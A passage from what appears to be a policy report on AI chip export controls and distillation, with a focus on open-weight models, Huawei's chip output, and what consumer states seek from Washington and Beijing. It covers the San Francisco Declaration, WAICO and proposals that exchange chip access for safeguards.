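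To distil a strong model, a developer trains its own model on the strong model's answers, which can include worked solutions that would be expensive to write by hand. Each question may look like ordinary use to the company that runs the strong model. Distillation does not require anyone to ship chips or copy the weights, so the diffusion framework's control on weights, which the November rule formally abolished, would not have prevented it.

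On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

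The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither claim includes a figure. To settle the question, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that. The second view seems more plausible, because a company that distils a model still needs chips to train and run its own.

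American developers could make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting suspicious accounts and hiding a model's reasoning. Honest users would get less for their money, and a Chinese developer could still open accounts through companies in other countries. The order against Anthropic in June showed that Washington can also cut off all foreigners. That would stop distillation of a new model through foreign accounts, but the model's developer would lose every foreign customer for it.

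### Open-weight models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a buyer anywhere can run one without US government permission. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that, as of 3 December, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October for cybersecurity, the ability that had worried officials most in June.

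American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years. The models are widely used, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

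Only China could stop the release of Chinese model weights, and it would lose influence abroad if it did. The House chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. The American models would help friendly buyers, but Chinese companies could download them too.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its expected output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Across the range of the estimate, the share is at most 6 per cent.

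About a third of those 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. South Korea could therefore do much to limit Huawei by policing its own memory exports, while the Netherlands and Japan control the machines that China needs to make better chips. Restricting these exports would cost all three countries Chinese business.

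Huawei compares better when a customer only wants to run a finished model, because memory speed then often matters more than calculating speed. If Huawei's best 2026 chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. A ministry that wanted to run an open-weight model might find that good enough, but Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. Huawei's AI chip revenue should rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), but Chinese demand is driving the growth.

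### Leakage to a rival and backfilling by a rival

When chips leak to China, each supplier gets less security for the sales it gives up. In the earlier repeated game, a supplier with a security benefit of 3 would show restraint if it valued next year's earnings at least 0.375 times as much as this year's. If leakage halves the benefit, C falls from 13 to 11.5 and the threshold rises to 4.5/8, or about 0.56. The Dutch government, for instance, has less reason to restrict ASML's sales if Chinese developers can rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

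Backfilling by China raises the buyers' outside option, O, so the suppliers could lose a buyer even if they all keep their promises to each other. With the earlier values of A = 100 and K = 20, if O rises from 50 to 60, a buyer needs an 80 per cent chance of lasting access before it joins, up from 70 per cent.

Better enforcement reduces leakage, but it can encourage backfilling. Customer checks and licences raise K, and Tan warns that they could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. The shortage of those chips limits the danger for now. The danger is greater for models, because China can supply another country with an open-weight model at almost no cost.

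Leakage can also lead to backfilling. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their most advanced models. If a company publishes the weights of a model it trained there, a Malaysian ministry can download that model instead of paying for an American service.

### Good models and scarce chips

Chatham House argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling is widespread, and developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to get more from less hardware. The three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and its closed rivals is strong evidence for this view.

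But Chinese firms are still short of compute. Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, about a seventh of the American share. Buildings and power are less scarce there. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, over two-fifths of the American total.

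The shortage can slow model development. Using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to a 2025 SemiAnalysis account. Epoch AI attributes the preference for Western chips partly to the buggy, poorly documented software that comes with Chinese ones. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

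Leakage also partly explains the small gap between the models. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal purchases and its own production. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 to 1 million rented gives a total of 2.5 to 2.9 million, so leakage accounts for slightly more than half. These are rough estimates from slightly different dates, but they suggest that American chips the controls failed to block helped Chinese developers keep up.

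The November rule will test this. If BIS enforces it and smuggling does not replace the lost supply, but Moonshot still releases models on its old schedule in 2027, the evidence will favour Chatham House's view.

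## What consumer states ask for and what they have been offered

The United States cannot enforce its November licensing rule without help from the countries where Chinese companies rent chips. Those countries also want frontier AI for themselves. Consumer states in general have asked fairly clearly for assured access, notice and published criteria before a cut-off, data centres and skills at home, a say in the rules, and freedom to go on dealing with China.

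### Access, and a warning before it ends

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governing AI includes ensuring that developing countries have access to it, since they most lack computing power, talent, data and money. A year later India and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they would greatly increase trade in AI processors and other data centre goods. They named no quantity and promised nothing about future licences. India can currently buy chips without a national cap, but has no guarantee that this will last.

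The Gulf states got firmer terms, including a specific number of chips for Qatar and licence-free purchases for the Emirati government and G42. A later administration could still drop these arrangements, as the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, made a broader promise in November 2026, describing a shared interest in advanced AI that is "widely available to all". According to The Next Web, France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the United States and China did not. The companies' signatures give less assurance than they seem to, because the June order showed that the US government can overrule an AI developer within hours.

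Since that order, European governments in particular have wanted to know when a supplier may cut them off. The European Commission asked in June that controls not discriminate against trusted partners. It did not get published criteria or a right to notice.

Advance notice would be a fairly small burden on a supplier except in an emergency, and it helps a buyer most when the buyer distrusts the supplier. In the buyer's condition pA + (1 − p)F − K ≥ O, a few months' warning raises F, the value a country keeps after access ends, because the country has time to save its work and move to another model. If the warning adds 10 to F, a buyer that puts the chance of lasting access at 0.9 gains 1, while a buyer that puts it at 0.5 gains 5. That may be why governments talked much more about notice after June 2026 than before.

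### Data centres, skills and money

Brazil wants computing power that its own companies can use. In September 2025 it issued a provisional measure offering tax relief to data centres that reserved at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the domestic market. Rwanda hosted a summit in Kigali in April 2025, where it and dozens of other African governments issued the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. They called for affordable computing infrastructure, training and a $60 billion fund, which they hoped to raise from public, private and charitable sources.

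The European Union can pay for more of its own capacity. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reported in October that the Commission now plans up to seven AI gigafactories and expects to choose in early 2027 which companies will build them. The gigafactories will presumably run mostly on American chips.

American public funding is small compared with these plans. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department said in March it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains. Divided equally among the partnership's 24 members, this would be about $10 million each, roughly the cost of adapting one open-weight model to a national language. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.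 A separate project to check cargo in Panama, worth up to $50 million, appeared in the federal grants listing with total funding of zero, which may be a clerical mistake.

Washington has also offered help with workforce skills. In September innovation ministers from the G20 agreed on a statement that covers workforce development, and *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, presents it as the start of an American answer to China. But Chinese representatives also joined the consensus, so a developing country did not have to side with Washington to benefit from it.

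A government that asks to host infrastructure cannot assume that its citizens want it. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub, which would be the size of 3,000 football fields. Focal News is a small San Francisco outlet, so it is not the best source for the size of a crowd in the Philippines.

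### A say in the rules

Singapore has been the clearest about which export controls it will enforce. In February 2025 a minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Singapore would enforce export controls that many countries had agreed, but had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Tan added that Singapore would not tolerate companies that used their presence there to evade such controls. The United States could therefore expect some help from Singapore with its unilateral controls, but not full enforcement.

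Brazil prefers the United Nations as the forum for governing AI. In July 2025 it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in Rio de Janeiro. Their statement on AI put the UN at the centre of global governance and defended every country's right to write its own rules and develop its own capacity. India and the United Arab Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, have since joined Pax Silica.

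The UN has taken up the demand. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Politics of Inevitability* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, that every nation needs a seat at the table. In November Guterres called on countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. Every member state could speak in such talks, but taking part would not give it a right to buy chips.

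Eight days after the Geneva meeting, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that, as the Geneva Graduate Institute describes it, would be funded by AI companies, answer to Washington, and vet frontier models before they reached the American market. It could work much faster than the UN, but its decisions would affect buyers everywhere, and the proposal gives those buyers no part in them.

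Britain's proposed Manchester Compact falls between the two. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but the announcement did not promise anyone access to frontier AI. Brazil, India and South Africa would have a say as G20 members, while Singapore and the Emirates would need an invitation.

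### Freedom to deal with China

Even supplier states ask for this. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while lobbying Washington over ASML's sales to China, and in a paper of 6 November the Dutch cabinet promised "stable and predictable relations" with both the United States and China. The digital economy minister, Willemijn Aerdts, said that the Netherlands did not need to do everything itself but wanted to decide its own direction (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). An opposition leader called the paper a "toothless tiger", and its only funding was €120 million that the cabinet had already set aside.

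Washington has become less patient with countries that want to join both American and Chinese AI groups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, summarises a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI opportunity. The letter would tell them that they could not also join China's AI framework, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters could not establish when or in what form the department would send it. The concern arose because Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had joined both groups.

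A buyer that agrees to exclusivity must pay for new equipment and also loses the Chinese systems it could have turned to after an American cut-off. In the earlier example, a buyer that loses a fallback worth 30 needs a 70 per cent chance of lasting access to accept the deal, up from 57 per cent, even if removing the Chinese equipment costs nothing. Washington would have to make its promises more reliable to win the same buyers.

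The table sets the demands beside what each buyer had received.

| Buyer | Main demand on record | What it had from Washington by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Access for developing countries | Pax Silica membership and chips without a national cap |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres at home | Chips without a licence for its government and G42, on strict conditions |
| Singapore | Controls that many countries have agreed | Pax Silica membership and a new licence requirement |
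| Brazil | UN-centred rules and capacity for its own companies | A new licence requirement |
| Rwanda | Affordable computing power, training and money | No chip agreement like those in the Gulf |
| European Union | Clear criteria and freedom to regulate | Pax Silica membership and a footnote |

The buyer with the most money, energy and strategic value to offer did best. Singapore and Brazil had mainly asked for rules made by more countries, but they were offered another rule made by the United States.

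### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat for the Pax Silica founders. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They comprise the partnership's seven founders and three of the buyers that joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines, and Taiwan, home of the company that makes most AI chips, did not sign.

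Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text, which defines two kinds of asset that the signatories should protect. A technology is "sensitive" if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could bring a large military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. These definitions are very wide. The economic leverage test alone might cover gallium, memory chips or a large cloud contract.

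The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI in the main sectors of the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for secure supply chains
- security and resilience

The State Department says that the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". That description is fair if "path" means that the action is still to come. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains that the declaration is a political text that brings no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and that any real measures depend on later decisions by the participants. Like the founding Pax Silica declaration, it has no common control list and no rule on backfilling.

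The San Francisco Declaration gives buyers less than it gives suppliers. It affirms the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technology but includes no numbers, notice period or criteria for refusing access. It is more concrete about restriction, calling for stronger enforcement of national policies against undue access to sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) presented the declaration to Emirati readers as a step against unauthorised transfers and misuse. The working groups might still help buyers, who could use the last one to ask for warnings before access is cut off and the one on hubs to ask for investment.

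### Objections from Europe

Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, disliked the term "superintelligence" and feared for their freedom to regulate. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, drew on this and other Western reports. It explains that some member states wanted more objective criteria because loose definitions could let Washington press its allies into new restrictions in the name of supply chain security.

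The argument over the word "superintelligence" was partly legal. The EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence", and a different word in an international text could create doubt about which law applied. The Commission asked for a note saying that the EU understood the term to mean AI, and the final declaration has a footnote saying that some participants understand it that way. Europe influenced the text before signing it, but the wide definitions remained.

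The member states authorised the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, but it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the following week.

It is unclear whether they did. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, still counted only the United States and nine others on 24 November. That suggests a delay, but the commentary may have been describing the original ceremony. The Dutch had a reason to wait, because their quarrel with Washington over ASML was worsening that month.

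### Singapore's licence requirement

Singapore signed on the Sunday. On the Monday, the US government announced that sellers would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, as well as to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which had not signed.

American officials had a particular reason to worry about Singapore, because tens of thousands of processors were missing from the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The declaration also encourages signatories to enforce their own controls more strictly, so Washington did not break its terms. The State Department organised the retreat and the Commerce Department issued the licensing rule, and one may have paid little attention to the other.

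Singapore's signature did not exempt it from the rule, and its government seems to have had neither a veto nor a public consultation. In the 1980s, under section 5(k), a country that adopted controls like CoCom's could expect easier licensing in return. A government now considering the San Francisco Declaration will see that Singapore faced stricter licensing within a day of signing, even if the two events were unrelated.

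Washington could still use the rule to bargain, by exempting Singapore in return for better checks on cloud customers, much as it exempted the Emirati government in July. Singapore would then have exchanged enforcement for access without conceding that it must obey unilateral controls. It said only that it was reviewing the rule.

### China's offer

China offers free models and membership of a new body. The Washington Examiner reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in China. President Xi Jinping presented it the next day in a speech aimed at developing countries. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes WAICO and Pax Silica as competing orders based on very different ideas about who should control access to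 AI.

The Chinese argument is mainly about inclusion. After the San Francisco ceremony, the foreign ministry said AI belonged to all humanity and countries should not form exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily added that a technologically strong country should provide "open, stable and predictable public goods". It also cited a September CSIS report that found many middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the two leaders, were "joining everything" rather than taking sides on AI regulation.

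Many governments sign every loose statement and attend every UN meeting, but Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework by August. India and the Emirates, for example, had signed the BRICS text on AI without joining WAICO. Governments evidently treat signing a statement that commits them to nothing differently from joining a rival organisation.

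China's open-weight models meet two of the buyers' demands quite well. A ministry that has downloaded one keeps it after any quarrel, so F is nearly as large as A. The ministry also needs no licence or notice, and it does not have to join WAICO. But a developer can keep its next model closed, leaving the buyer with an older one that becomes less useful each year.

Hardware is a bigger problem. Huawei cannot make enough chips for Chinese customers, let alone for a national data centre in Rwanda or Brazil. China could still help such countries with models, training and engineers, but the countries would have to run large services on American chips or wait for Chinese ones.

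There are also reasons to doubt that China would be a more predictable supplier. Stanciuc notes that it used its near-monopolies in minerals to retaliate during the tariff war. WAICO is not equally open to everyone in practice. The Commission said on 23 October that the EU had received no formal invitation, EconoTimes reported. Because China hosts and leads the organisation, smaller members may get a seat without much influence over Beijing's own decisions. This has not yet been tested, because WAICO is only a few months old.

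### Proposals to exchange access for safeguards

Researchers have proposed more formal bargains. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the NPT, and O'Keefe's Chips for Peace is modelled on Atoms for Peace. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole countries, as international aviation bodies check national regulators. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for leading AI countries to share resources, access or money with others.

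| Proposal | What suppliers give | What buyers give | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Regulation of frontier AI, including checks on data centres | An International AI Agency |
| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of frontier AI | Regulation at home and help in restricting outsiders | The members, in a way still to be settled |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Trade in AI products, and possibly chips | National oversight that meets a common standard | An International AI Organization |
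| Benefit sharing | Computing power, use of models, or money | Whatever the parties negotiate | Depends on what they share |

Under Belfield's plan, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified the country's rules for frontier AI. This is clearer than the diffusion framework's tiers, because buyers would know how to qualify. Suppliers could still refuse to sell to a certified country. The certificate would mainly make refusal embarrassing, because they could no longer say that the country's rules were too weak. A reserve of computing power under the agency's control, similar to the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, would do more for buyers, although chips, unlike uranium, go out of date.

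The plan's greatest difficulty is the United States. American companies import most of their AI chips from Asia, so a rule applied consistently would require the United States to have a certificate too. It is hard to imagine an agency withholding one, or Taiwan refusing to ship chips to Nvidia's American customers if the agency did. If the agency exempted the United States, buyers could complain of a double standard, as they have about the NPT.

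O'Keefe relies less on an international agency. Members of Chips for Peace would promise to share the benefits of AI, particularly with countries that would otherwise miss out, and suppliers other than the United States could enforce that promise. If the United States kept the benefits for itself, the Netherlands or South Korea would have less reason to restrict their own exports. A country that doesn't control a chokepoint in the supply chain could complain but would have no such leverage.

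The word "benefits" is also too vague. Eisenhower promised a bank of fissionable material in 1953, but within three years the suppliers had written a statute that did not oblige them to provide any. A similar promise for AI would need to specify quantities and dates from the start, such as a set number of processor hours each year for a named group of hospitals or universities.

Trager and colleagues' proposal would put buyers in a stronger position than the other proposals, which give them almost no way to punish a supplier. An organisation would certify countries' oversight of civilian AI, and its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. Members could also refuse to export AI hardware to those countries. The import ban would apply to suppliers too, so the United States could lose access to the European and Indian markets if its government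 abandoned its safety rules.

Few governments would carry out the threat. As AI spreads through the economy, banning goods that embody it comes close to banning all trade with the country concerned. Europe has been reluctant to restrict far smaller amounts of business with China, and it would be very unlikely to stop importing from the United States because an auditor had criticised an American regulator. The threat of a narrower ban, such as one on frontier models and the cloud services that sell them, would be more credible.

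Under both certification schemes, it is also easier to check a country's laws and regulators than how its chips are used. A country can have a good law and competent officials and still contain a front company that rents its processors to somebody else. Belfield's agency would need regular reports from data centres, and inspectors who could compare those reports with what the machines were doing.

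Dennis and colleagues propose several options rather than a single treaty, which makes it easier to start. The risk that a supplier will renege depends heavily on the option chosen. Money and delivered chips are much safer for a buyer than access to a hosted model, which a supplier can end in an hour. But delivered chips are also much harder for the supplier to police.

Qatar's agreement splits the chips between its national company and American operators as a compromise between these two worries. A poorer country might accept a similar division, in which an aid agency paid for a small national cluster and a supplier donated access to its models. In a dispute with the supplier, the country would lose the donated models, which are the better service, but keep enough computing power for its most important work.

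### What middle powers could offer together

Consumer states can strengthen their position without waiting for a supplier to propose a bargain, but there is disagreement about how. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, a race they could even lead. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies that let a country influence, develop and use the technology in its own interest. Leicht and Ball's approach raises the value of access. It also makes a cut-off more damaging, so a country that follows it has more reason to ask for advance notice and a backup.

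Acting together might get buyers better terms than either approach alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* finds that middle powers default to a framework convened by Washington when they have not built their own, despite their growing distrust of the United States. France's initial opposition to Pax Silica shows how hard it is to reach a joint position even within Europe. On Tran's account, some countries gain from staying uncommitted, so they have little interest in binding themselves to a group of other buyers.

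A small group could include the Netherlands and the partners its cabinet has listed: Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and other EU countries. Together they make the world's EUV machines, most of its high-bandwidth memory and a large part of its silicon wafers. They could offer Washington closer enforcement against China and ask in return for written guarantees of access to models, with notice and an exemption for hospitals and security agencies. The group could check compliance itself, because its members would know at once if they lost access to a model.

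Such a group could also answer a cut-off by delaying the machines or memory that American companies need. This would be the most serious penalty available to any buyer, but it would also hurt the group. ASML and the Korean memory makers rely on American technology, so Washington could retaliate under its extraterritorial rules. The delays would also cause a chip shortage, which would hold up the models the group wanted to keep access to.
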